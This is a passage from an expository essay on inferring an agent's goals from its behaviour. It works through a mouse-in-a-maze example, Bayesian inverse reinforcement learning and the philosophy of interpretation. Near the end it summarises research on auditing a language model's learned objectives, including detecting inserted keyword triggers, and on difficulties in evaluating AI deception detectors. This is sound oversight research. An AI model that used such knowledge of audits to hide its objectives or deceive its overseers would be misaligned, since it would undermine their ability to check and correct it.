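With n₀ = 50, the coarsened posterior for the indifferent mouse also stabilises, but slowly. After 1,000 visits, a typical imbalance still provides 4.8 bits of evidence, so the probability of "wants cheese" is 99 or 13 per cent, depending on the direction of the imbalance. After 10,000 visits the probabilities are 92 and 57 per cent, and after a million they are 82 and 78, close to the 80 per cent that simplicity alone would give. Miller and Dunson prove that, with unlimited data, small changes in the distribution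 of the data lead to small changes in the coarsened posterior, as long as the measure of distance is continuous.

The method assumes that the corruption is small, which isn't true of this mouse. If we treat its behaviour as a corrupted version of "wants cheese with 10 per cent errors", the frequency has moved from 0.9 to 0.5, a relative entropy of 0.51 in natural-log units. Setting the mean distance to 0.51 gives n₀ ≈ 2, so the whole history would count as about two visits. Even a mouse that went to the cheese 1,000 times in a row would give odds of only about 320 to 1.

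The cap also limits how complex an inferred goal can be. Each two-way choice can favor a goal over coin flips by at most one bit, so with n₀ = 50 the fit can contribute at most 50 bits. A goal that takes 100 bits to describe would always lose to the constant function, even if the mouse pursued it perfectly.

In one of their simulations, each value in a time series depended on the previous four, plus a small periodic disturbance that the models couldn't represent. As the data grew, the ordinary posterior favoured models with many more than four terms, while the coarsened posterior concentrated on models with four. With 10,000 data points, any n₀ from 100 to 1,200 put most of the probability on four terms. In a regression example, the coarsened posterior covered the true values but was much wider than necessary for one of them.

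Li, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that finding a suitable threshold can take dozens of runs, and that coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness. In their experiments, coarsening was often robust but sometimes failed in simple cases. It also discounts all observations equally, which may be wasteful if only a few are bad. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) gives individual observations different weights.

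### Lowering β as the data grow

Coarsening amounts to lowering β on the fit as the history gets longer. Using a fixed β below 1 is simpler. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, propose such an exponent on the likelihood and call it the learning rate. In their regression examples, the models wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere, and the ordinary posterior moved to worse and more complex models as the sample grew.

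For the indifferent mouse, a fixed β only delays the problem. At β = 0.01, a typical imbalance is worth 1 bit after 1,000 visits, but 10 bits after 100,000 and 32 after a million. To stop this growth, β has to fall at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. If β equals 1/√n, a typical imbalance is worth 3.17 bits however many visits there are.

But if β falls as fast as 1/n, the evidence for a real preference also stops growing. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 52 per cent of the time. With β = 1/√n, its behaviour gives an expected 10 bits in favour of "wants cheese" after about 6,200 visits. With the coarsened posterior at n₀ = 50, it never gives more than 6.3 bits. A rate between the two, such as β = n^(−0.75), makes chance imbalances fade while the evidence for real preferences still grows without limit, though very slowly. All of this assumes that β applies only to the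 fit and does not change the weight on description length.

### Have these remedies been tried on goals?

Bagging and coarsening have been used in biology and regression, but nobody appears to have tested either on utilities inferred from an agent's behaviour. The closest recent use of a lower β is in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which weights several reward models by a posterior that can be made flatter or sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives. Those models score partial solutions to a problem, and the method doesn't infer what any agent wants.

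Robotics researchers have tried a different remedy when inferring objectives. They estimate how well any of the candidates explains the behaviour. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot's candidate objectives don't include distance to the table, it will take the push as evidence for one of the wrong objectives. They argue that keeping a posterior doesn't prevent this, because it only represents uncertainty about which candidate is correct, not whether any of them is.

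Their robot therefore infers the person's rationality parameter, α, together with the objective. When no candidate explains the push well, the inferred α is low for all of them, and the push changes the robot's beliefs little. This is the same idea as leaving the mouse's error rate open. They tested the method with demonstrations and physical corrections on a robot arm with seven joints, but only for motion planning with a few possible objectives. They also warn that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise if one of its candidates fits the input fairly well. This is more likely when the robot has many candidates, and only more varied input can reveal the mistake.

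Recent papers on reward inference reach mixed conclusions about how much a wrong model of behaviour matters. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes inference from a fixed behavioural model as potentially very brittle, and proposes learning how behaviour relates to rewards from tasks whose rewards are already known. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more reassuring about mild errors. It finds that if the expert behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one, the learned reward works about as well in new settings as the expert does. Getting the expert's randomness wrong is again harmless, within limits. But this result requires some candidate reward to predict the behaviour exactly, and the indifferent mouse is a problem because neither "wants cheese" nor "wants water" does.

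## What does the stable answer cost in interpretability?

"Wants cheese" is a short, useful description of a mouse. It lets us predict what the mouse will do in a new maze, and we can test it by moving the cheese or act on it by giving the mouse some. A posterior over utilities changes less abruptly than a single ascribed goal, but it is a list of goals with a probability for each. Its usefulness depends on how much those goals differ and how the observer summarises them.

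### Thirty-two goals for one mouse

The mouse in the earlier example makes five mistakes at 100 junctions. The observer can say that it wants cheese everywhere and slipped five times, that it wanted all five wrong turns, or that it wanted some of them and not others. Each wrong turn may or may not be an exception to wanting cheese, so there are 2^5 = 32 candidate goals. The numbers are again made up, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1.

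A goal that lists four of the five mistakes has a shorter description than the full list, which improves its score by 0.7 × (36.17 − 31.90) = 2.98 bits. But it leaves one mistake unexplained, which costs 6.66 bits of fit, so it trails the full list by 3.67 bits. The same calculation for the other candidates gives this posterior:

| Mistakes listed as exceptions | Number of such goals | Bits behind the leader | Probability of each | Probability together |
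|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 0 | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Four | 5 | 3.67 | 3.7% | 18.4% |
| Three | 10 | 6.10 | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| Two | 10 | 7.62 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| One | 5 | 8.30 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| None (the plain goal) | 1 | 0.93 | 24.7% | 24.7% |

No goal has a majority. The 30 partial lists have 28 per cent in total, with less than 4 per cent each. Yet all 32 goals agree on 95 of the 100 junctions. After four mistakes, the plain goal led with 46 per cent, the list of those four mistakes had 35 per cent, and the partial lists had 19 per cent in total.

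The posterior is this spread out only because λ is below 1. At λ = 1, the plain goal would have a probability of 99.5 per cent after five mistakes, and an observer could report that goal alone.

This posterior is hard to state briefly. Ten mistakes would give 1,024 candidate goals and twenty would give over a million, too many for anyone to read. But it gives better predictions than any single goal. If the mouse enters a new maze that contains none of the five junctions, all 32 goals lead to the same prediction, that it will go for the cheese. If the new maze reuses those junctions, the goals lead to different predictions, so the observer knows in advance that predictions there are unsafe. Someone who reported only the leading goal would predict with equal confidence in both mazes.

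The posterior is harder to check. If a mouse takes the cheese at all five junctions on its next run, that is strong evidence against the full list of exceptions, but it doesn't contradict an observer who gave that list a probability of 47 per cent. We can test such probabilities only over many mice or many predictions.

Shortening the report to one probability per junction would leave out the correlation between junctions. The posterior gives a 33 per cent probability that the mouse wants the cheese at any given junction, and a 25 per cent probability that it wants the cheese at all five. A reader who had only the first number and treated the junctions as independent would calculate the second as 0.33^5, or 0.4 per cent.

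### Ways to summarise it

The simplest summary is the *mode*, the most probable goal. This is the point estimate again, with its jump at the fifth mistake.

The *mean* averages the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose taking the cheese at a junction is worth +1 under a goal that favors taking it there and −1 under one that favors avoiding it. After four mistakes, the mean value of the cheese at each of those four junctions is 0.04. After a fifth mistake, it is −0.34 at all five junctions. If the scores changed continuously, the mean would too.

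The best policy for the mean still changes abruptly. It collects all 100 pieces after four mistakes and only 95 after five, because the best turn reverses when a value passes through zero. So an assistant that keeps a posterior still faces this jump if it has to choose a turn. But the posterior can help, because a value of 0.04 shows that the two turns are almost equally good in expectation, and the assistant could then ask the mouse's owner, if there is one.

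The mean also depends on how we scale the utilities, although scaling doesn't change which policy is best under any goal. Suppose there is a 70 per cent probability that the mouse values all the cheese in the maze equally, and a 30 per cent probability that it wants only to avoid the cheese at junction 7. If we scale each goal so that its best and worst policies differ by 1, each piece of cheese is worth only 0.01 under the first goal. The mean value of the cheese at junction 7 is then 0.7 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 1 ≈ −0.29, so an assistant should avoid it. If we instead scale each goal so that its most important junction is worth 1 or −1, the mean is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so an assistant should take it. The mouse's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer either scaling.

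The best policy under the mean utility function may also be one that isn't optimal under any candidate. If "wants cheese" and "wants water" are equally probable, and each assigns 1 to its own goal, 0 to the other and 0.6 to a third dish, then the third dish has a mean utility of 0.6, while cheese and water each have 0.5. Serving the third dish is sensible for an assistant that doesn't know the mouse's tastes, but predicting that the mouse will choose it is wrong, because a mouse with either goal would ignore it.

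A third summary is the set of candidates close to the best one, similar to the sets Soloff and colleagues use for classifiers. If we include every goal within one bit of the best, the set contains the plain goal and the four-item list after four mistakes, and the plain goal and the five-item list after five. The plain goal is in both sets, so the two reports don't contradict each other. With a cutoff of 0.9 bits, the sets would have no goal in common, because the plain goal is 0.93 bits behind after the fifth mistake. If we choose the set by probability instead, it soon gets long. Covering 95 per cent of the posterior after five mistakes takes 15 of the 32 goals.

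The observer can also group goals that lead to similar behaviour and report the probability of each group. In this maze, the best policies for any two of the 32 goals differ at five junctions at most, so an assistant that pursued the wrong goal would lose at most 5 per cent. If the observer puts all 32 in one group called "wants cheese almost everywhere", the fifth mistake does not change the answer. This description is short, stable and useful to anyone who wants to help the mouse in the same maze. But like the regret, the grouping depends on the maze, and it would fail in a maze made up only of the disputed junctions.

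The observer's last option is to report only what all the likely goals agree on. After four mistakes, they agree that the mouse wants the cheese at 96 junctions (ignoring goals with a combined probability of 0.1 per cent), and after five, at 95. This summary loses one junction with each mistake, so it never changes suddenly. But listing the junctions it leaves out takes as many bits as the exception list. "At least 95 of the 100" is shorter, but it doesn't show where the mouse's behaviour is in doubt.

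| Summary | After four mistakes | After the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | wants cheese | wants cheese, with five exceptions |
| Mean value of the cheese at the first four mistakes | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Mean value of the cheese at the fifth | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Goals within one bit of the best | plain goal, list of four | plain goal, list of five |
| Group of similar goals | wants cheese almost everywhere | wants cheese almost everywhere |
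| Agreed by all likely goals | cheese at 96 junctions | cheese at 95 junctions |

### Mode or mean?

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) argues for estimating the reward function by the mode rather than the mean, because the mean averages over all reward functions, including the many that don't fit the behaviour. The best policy for the mean may therefore differ from the policy the observer saw.

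An example with five states in a row illustrates this. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always returns it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the agent should always try to go right. The observer sees it do so in every state and has to infer the two end rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The best policy for the posterior mean wrongly keeps the agent at the left end when it is already there. With a uniform prior, it also wrongly sends the agent back there from the second state. The best policy for the mode is correct in both cases.

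The example favours the mode more than it seems to. Choi and Kim say they set the prior mean to the true rewards, using normal distributions centred at 0.1 and 1 with variance 1. But restricting the rewards to between 0 and 1 moves the means to about 0.47 and 0.54, while the prior's mode stays exactly at the true rewards.

The reward functions for which a given policy is optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so an average of such functions satisfies them too. The observed policy can therefore fail to be optimal under the posterior mean only if the posterior gives some probability to reward functions under which that policy isn't optimal. Grouping reward functions by their optimal policy, then averaging within a group, avoids this problem.

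In Choi and Kim's first experiment, an agent moved around grids of 24 by 24 or 32 by 32 squares, divided into regions with unknown rewards, and the observer had ten trajectories of 50 steps. We can compare the mean and the mode in four settings where both used the same prior and likelihood. When the prior was the distribution the rewards were drawn from, the mode's policies lost less value in all four settings (0.16 against 2.21 in the simplest one), and its estimated rewards were slightly closer to the truth. With a uniform prior, the mean's estimates were closer to the true rewards in all four settings, and its policy was better in one of them. Choi and Kim nonetheless write that the mode was consistently better on both measures.

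The second experiment was a car race with 3,150 states. One simulated driver valued reaching the goal at 1 and driving fast at 0.1. The two estimates of these values were similar, with the mean at 0.96 and 0.32 and the mode at 1.00 and 0.29. Yet the mean's policy took 33.0 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 24.8 for the mode's and 20.4 for the driver's own, because it stayed on the track to collect the reward for speed. Small differences between summaries can therefore matter a lot when they are used to choose a policy.

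These experiments test accuracy, not how the results respond to small changes in behaviour. The mode did give more consistent results than the mean over the ten sets of training data in the car race (24.8 ± 1.9 steps, against 33.0 ± 6.4). This may be because a posterior over a few continuous weights can have only one important peak, so the mode cannot jump to another. The researchers also estimated the mean by random sampling, which adds some variation.

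Choi and Kim show that five earlier methods for inferring rewards are equivalent to taking the posterior mode under a suitable prior and likelihood. Much of the field's standard practice therefore amounts to choosing the single most probable reward function.

### Why sparse answers are unstable

Statisticians have studied a similar conflict in regression, where a method predicts a number from many features by giving each feature a weight. A *sparse* method sets most of the weights to zero, so people can read its answer as a short list of the features that matter. The best-known sparse method, the *Lasso*, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove that no method can be both sparse and stable. Their earlier paper, *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), contains a short proof that the Lasso isn't stable.

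The proof uses two definitions. A method's *uniform stability bound* limits how much its error on any new case can change when we remove one example from any training set. Its *trivial bound* is the largest error it can make on any new case whose correct answer is zero, after training on any data. For *ridge regression*, which penalises the squares of the weights, the stability bound shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. The Lasso's stability bound can never be smaller than its trivial bound for a problem with half as many features, and that trivial bound doesn't shrink as the number of examples grows.

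To prove this, we take the training set and the new case on which the Lasso makes its worst error, and add a copy of every feature. The method can put its weights on the originals or on the copies, with the same fit and penalty. We then add one training example whose correct answer is zero. Its original features are all zero, and its copied features have the values from the worst case. Weights on the originals predict this example perfectly, so they become the best solution. If we remove the example, weights on the copies are just as good, and a method that chooses them makes the worst possible error on the removed example.

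The proof depends on how the method breaks the tie. If it preferred the originals, we could swap the originals and the twins in the added example. If it split the weight equally between them, as ridge regression does, the change would be smaller, but the solution would use twice as many features as necessary.

The same argument applies to goals that are hard to tell apart. Suppose every piece of cheese in the maze lies on a yellow tile, except at one junction, where the cheese is on a white tile and the yellow tile is bare. "Wants cheese" and "wants yellow tiles" take 8 bits each. The mouse chooses the cheese on the white tile, so "wants cheese" fits better. Without that one choice, the two goals fit equally well, and the rule may select "wants yellow tiles". In a new maze where all the cheese is on white tiles, an assistant that looked for yellow tiles would find no cheese.

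With a 10 per cent error rate, the posterior probability of "wants cheese" is 90 per cent with the deciding choice and 50 per cent without it. The posterior divides its weight between the twin goals, much as ridge regression does, so the observer has to report two goals when one would have been enough.

The theorem doesn't cover description length, because a short goal isn't always sparse. "Counts pieces of cheese" has a short program but gives weight to all 100 junctions, while a goal that gives weight to only five scattered junctions is sparse but takes longer to describe. The theorem is also about the worst case. A short answer is also stable if it leads by a large margin, but a lead of a bit or two isn't enough, because a single choice can outweigh it.

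### Which doubts can more behaviour remove?

A reader who hears that the posterior is spread over many goals will want to know whether watching longer would help. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, divide the uncertainty in a way that helps to answer this. In their setting, someone pursues an unknown goal G while an observer sees the resulting sequence of states, ξ. Let Z be the behaviour that the goal leads to, so that goals with the same policy share the same Z. Then

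H(G | ξ) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | ξ)

where H is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is *goal-policy aliasing*, the uncertainty that remains because different goals produce the same behaviour. The second is *policy-trajectory ambiguity*, the uncertainty about which behaviour produced what the observer saw.

If 100 equally probable goals lead to only two behaviours, identifying the goal takes 6.64 bits, but watching can supply at most one bit. Further watching in the same environment cannot reduce aliasing, though it can reduce ambiguity if the person keeps the same goal and the behaviours lead to different outcomes often enough.

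Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured both parts in 50,000 random one-step problems. In each problem, a person wanted one of five outcomes and chose, from eight actions, the one most likely to produce it. Identifying the goal required 2.32 bits. On average, the outcome revealed 0.50 bits, ambiguity accounted for 1.69 and aliasing for 0.14, so most of the remaining doubt came from noise. Aliasing occurred in a third of the problems, when two goals had the same best action. There was little room for it because each goal concerned a different outcome. Aliasing could be greater for the mouse, because a list of its possible goals could include many that differ only about mazes it never enters.

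For the mouse with five mistakes, the posterior over 32 goals has an entropy of 2.66 bits. Each goal has its own best route, so none of this uncertainty comes from aliasing, and a second run of the maze could resolve it. If the mouse misses the cheese at the same five junctions, it has made ten mistakes in 200 choices under the plain goal and none under the five-item list, which then leads by 29 bits. If it makes five mistakes at other junctions, all 32 goals fit equally well, and the plain goal leads by at least 11 bits because it is the shortest.

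Suppose the maze has a wing that has always been closed. "Wants cheese" and "wants cheese, except in the closed wing" lead to the same behaviour on every run. The first scores higher because it is simpler, but the observer can tell them apart only by opening the wing. Reporting how much of the doubt more runs could resolve, and how much only a different maze could, adds just two numbers to the summary and shows the reader which to try.

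### Posteriors over a language model's objectives

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a posterior over a language model's objectives so that an auditor can see how uncertain the result is. They took models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and trained a copy of each to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They collected pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one from the trained copy and one from the original, and tried to recover the reward from the pairs alone.

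The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text. The method assumes the probability of preferring one text to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward. It starts with a normal prior centred on zero for each weight and approximates the posterior with a normal distribution. The researchers divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

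For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the inferred reward scored the trained copy's text higher in 75 per cent of pairs and clearly separated toxic from non-toxic text. On a second task, helpfulness, the figure was about 73 per cent.

The spread of the posterior was itself useful. In one test, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured how well different signals identified the affected outputs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, the reward computed from the posterior mean scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance of the reward under the posterior scored 0.86 to 0.88. An auditor with only a single best estimate could not have computed that variance.

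Much of this success may come from the variance tracking a simpler quantity, the distance between a text's features and those of the training data. The two had a correlation of 0.989. With a weighted sum of standardised features, the variance grows almost automatically with that distance. An auditor might get a similar warning from the distance alone, without inferring any objective, but the comparison didn't include it.

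Bou and colleagues also treat the narrowing of the posterior as evidence that the objective is better identified. A logarithmic measure of the posterior's overall spread was −196 after one round of fitting and −897 after five, although the two versions predicted preferences about equally well. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives all at once or in five parts, so if both versions used the same pairs, the difference must come from the approximation. The measure is also a total over all the weights. If there are 2,048 of them, matching the width of the model's internal representation, the variance of a typical weight was only about 29 per cent smaller after five rounds than after one.

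They suggest that a posterior that widens between rounds would signal conflicting evidence. But with a normal prior and a logistic likelihood, a properly fitted approximation can only get narrower with more pairs, even if the pairs contradict one another. So we can't tell from the narrowing whether the true objective is among the candidates. An observer has the same problem with an indifferent mouse.

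The researchers tested whether the inferred reward was good enough to act on by using it to train the original model. This required a single reward function, so they took the posterior mean. Training with the mean from the first round led the model to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training with the means from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward did, and the text remained fluent.

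An auditor can use this method to test a hypothesis, such as that the model prefers less toxic text, and to find inputs where the inferred reward is unreliable. The result is a long list of weights on unnamed features, not a statement like "wants cheese". The researchers knew to look for toxicity because they had trained the model to prefer less toxic text. They acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive for complex behaviour, and that their tests used a classifier instead of human judgement.

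Language models are harder to interpret because the observer may know neither their goals nor their beliefs. If a dog runs to unattended food, we can assume that it wants food and work out what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so its behaviour leaves its intentions "very underdetermined". In ordinary conversation, a model's statements are its only actions, so an observer can't check one against the other. The paper suggests studying models that act as agents, for example by writing and running code, because their actions may contradict their statements. Until an observer can determine the beliefs, a posterior over goals alone will be too narrow. It should cover pairs of goals and beliefs, which makes it even harder to summarise.

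## If the best explanation is unstable, does the system have a goal?

If one more wrong turn can change the best explanation from "wants cheese" to "wants cheese, except at these five junctions", perhaps the mouse has neither goal, or there is no fact about which of the two it has. In that case, it would be a mistake to interpret a posterior over utilities as uncertainty about which candidate is the mouse's real goal.

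### Patterns and noise

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) treats beliefs and desires as patterns in behaviour. Its simplest example is a picture of 900 dots that shows five black bars with random noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the wrong dots is shorter even if a quarter of the dots are wrong, since the list then takes about 725 bits. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Someone who needs an exact copy will list the exceptions, but "bars with 25 per cent noise" is enough if only the general look matters.

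The score measures the same kind of saving. Suppose again that a mouse makes five mistakes at 100 junctions. Copying its route takes 100 bits. Stating the goal "wants cheese" takes 8 bits, and picking out the route from all those that do at least as well takes another 26.2, ignoring the few bits needed to say how many mistakes there were. The total is 34.2 bits, so the goal saves 65.8 bits, which is its score at λ = 1. The goal with five exceptions saves 55.8 bits. Both are real patterns by Dennett's criterion, which doesn't require us to pick the shortest description.

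Dennett then imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. If both make money, there may be no grounds for saying that only one is right. The same can happen when they interpret a person, Ella. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can attribute his failure to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. As long as both do well overall, and neither can learn from the cases where the other wins, Dennett thinks that no deeper fact determines which interpretation is correct. He allows that some interpretations are wrong, because defending them takes increasingly far-fetched additions.

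This view gives different answers for different jumps. The mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.484 is at the point where the best explanation switches between "wants cheese" and "wants water", but anyone who bet on either goal, expecting only 10 per cent errors, would lose money. Neither pattern is real, so the jump is between two bad descriptions. For the mouse with five mistakes, both descriptions work on the behaviour so far, but they give different predictions for its next run. A second run would probably show which is right, whereas Dennett's indeterminacy requires a disagreement that persists.

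Such a disagreement is hard to construct. Suppose the cheese lies on a yellow tile at 80 of the 100 junctions, and the mouse always takes it there. At the other 20, one turn has cheese on a white tile and the other has a bare yellow tile. The mouse takes each kind ten times, in no pattern. "Wants cheese" and "wants yellow tiles" then both make ten errors. If each takes 8 bits to describe, each scores 47.9, and more behaviour of the same kind won't separate them. But a third goal, "wants cheese or a yellow tile and doesn't mind which", makes no errors. Its fit is 80 bits, so it scores higher than both if its description takes less than 32 bits. When two interpretations are right equally often, and at random, in the cases where they disagree, that is evidence that the system is indifferent in those cases. The tie lasts only if combining the two interpretations takes more bits than it saves.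 That is unlikely for this mouse but quite possible for Ella, because the situations in which Jones and Brown disagree about her may have no short description.

### Simpler contents as tie-breakers

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Among other constraints, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be ones that we might have had in his place. Lewis accepts indeterminacy when no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several compromises are equally good, and he suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refuses to believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that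 we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

Choosing between the plain goal and the exception list requires this kind of compromise. "Wants cheese" is easy to understand but gives no reason for five of the mouse's turns. The exception list covers those turns too, but it is a strange thing to want. So Lewis could accept that nothing determines which of the two goals the mouse has.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argues that fit alone leaves far too many interpretations. If two possible worlds differ only in ways that never affect Karl's evidence or behaviour, we can swap the values he supposedly gives them and the new interpretation will fit exactly as well, however perverse it is. Mindermann and Armstrong's argument about rewards and planners leads to a similar conclusion. Lewis's remedy is that some contents are more eligible than others because they involve more natural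 properties, which group together things that really are alike. Wanting a long life is more eligible than wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. A person could have the second desire, but we should attribute the first by default unless something they do or think counts in favour of the second.

Lewis is explaining what content is, not describing what people usually want. For a state to have a certain content is for a high-scoring interpretation to assign it that content. If we applied this to a single run of the maze, the fifth wrong turn could change what the mouse had wanted all along. But Lewis also counts what the subject would do in other circumstances, and one slip changes very little about that.

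A simplicity penalty can substitute for eligibility only after we have chosen a language for describing goals. Lewis discusses the same problem for laws of nature. Any theory, however complicated, becomes a single short axiom if we invent a word for the things that exist in worlds where the theory is true. In the same way, we could invent a one-symbol name for "wants cheese, except at these five junctions". Lewis proposes that the basic vocabulary should refer only to perfectly natural properties. Description length has no such restriction. Even if we added it, being cheese is not a perfectly natural property, so we would have to define it in more basic terms before comparing goals.

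This would probably rule out very contrived goals, but it is too imprecise to settle a near-tie. With five mistakes at λ = 0.7, the exception list leads by 0.93 bits, but the plain goal would lead by 0.47 bits if stating that there are exceptions took 12 bits instead of 10. Lewis says that naturalness comes in degrees, but he gives no way to measure it to within two bits, and he says that what makes a formulation simple is an unsolved problem. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) aims for a more realist version of Dennett's view, on which a system has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation that links the system to the pattern. But the length of that program also depends on the language it is written in.

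It therefore matters where a lead comes from. When a mouse goes to the cheese on 900 of 1,000 visits, nearly all of the 2,500-bit lead over "wants water" comes from behaviour, and changing the language by 100 bits would not change which explanation is best. The plain goal's 10-bit lead over the exception list at λ = 1 comes entirely from the language, so a different language could reverse it.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

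Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a measure such as the one MacDermott and colleagues propose shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

One of their arguments concerns how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Does it want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later? More generally, they ask how we can distinguish a goal with a list of conditions from one with an extra condition. Observed behaviour can't distinguish them if the extra condition has always held. If all the cheese in the maze has been cheddar, "wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" fit equally well, and the best explanation is whichever has the shorter description. We could offer the mouse some Brie, but there would always be further conditions to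 test.

A system may have a goal even if the best explanation of its behavior is unstable. Brons (2019) argues in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* that when we report a belief, we describe what someone believes without specifying its exact content. If the same is true of goals, "wants cheese" can correctly describe a mouse even if nothing determines whether it wants cheddar in particular.

Other objections concern the models. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is acting optimally. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives this mouse a score of 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a maze. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best choice for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This seriously limits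 the measure's practical use, but the score can still have a definite value.

A measure that depends on a model can also yield good predictions. Once we fix the language, the prior and the list of candidates, everyone computes the same scores, and the success of the resulting predictions doesn't depend on who makes them. Dennett defends everyday talk of beliefs and desires in this way, arguing that people do well by relying on it, while nobody has got rich by betting on astrology. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

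The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because two interpretations can disagree about what a person will do next. The comparison also fails when two goals score almost equally, because changing the language can change which one scores higher, whereas converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer.

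Most policies in the 100-junction maze are far from any tie if the only candidates are an 8-bit cheese-counter and a 1-bit constant function. These tie when the cheese-counter's fit is 7 bits. By the definition of tail-probability fit, at most one route in 64 has a fit of 6 bits or more, so fewer than 2 per cent of routes are within a bit of the tie. But the constant function wins on more than 99 per cent of routes, so the calculation mostly shows that a random policy has no goal. The systems people want to interpret aren't random policies, and nobody knows how many of them are close to a tie. With the exception list as a third candidate, every mouse with a few mistakes is about 10 bits from a tie, and whether that is far depends on the language.

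### Changing what the mouse's actions do

One run doesn't show what the mouse would have done if things had been different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. A method that looks only at the rock's behavior might count it as an agent that stops water, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects.

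In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can move the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, or change the ice, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it. These two changes separate three explanations that agree in the original setting:

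| Setting | Wants cheese | Wants to be on the right-hand square | Always chooses right from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | right |
| Cheese usually on the left | left | right | right |
| Mouse usually slides the wrong way | left | left | right |
| Both changes | right | left | right |

If two candidate goals are each modelled with a 10 per cent error rate, every trial in which they call for opposite choices adds an average of 2.54 bits to the true goal's lead. Twenty such trials add about 50 bits, enough to outweigh the effect of a modest change of language.

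However, experiments can't eliminate ties. The mouse's behaviour across all the settings is a longer policy, and the argument that every rule must jump somewhere applies to that policy too. A mouse that follows the cheese half the times we move it could be at a new tie. If two goals differ only in settings that nobody has tried, only their description lengths separate them. Arghal and colleagues report that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly to new environments. Those assumptions exclude the slips that make the goal unstable.

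The result also depends on what we count as the system. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known this. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. This suggests testing the five wrong turns by retraining the policy several times. If it makes mistakes at different junctions each time, they are probably slips. Other mice could provide similar evidence. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admits that he stated Karl's problem in an "unduly individualistic way", because others of Karl's kind matter too.

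### Looking for the goal inside

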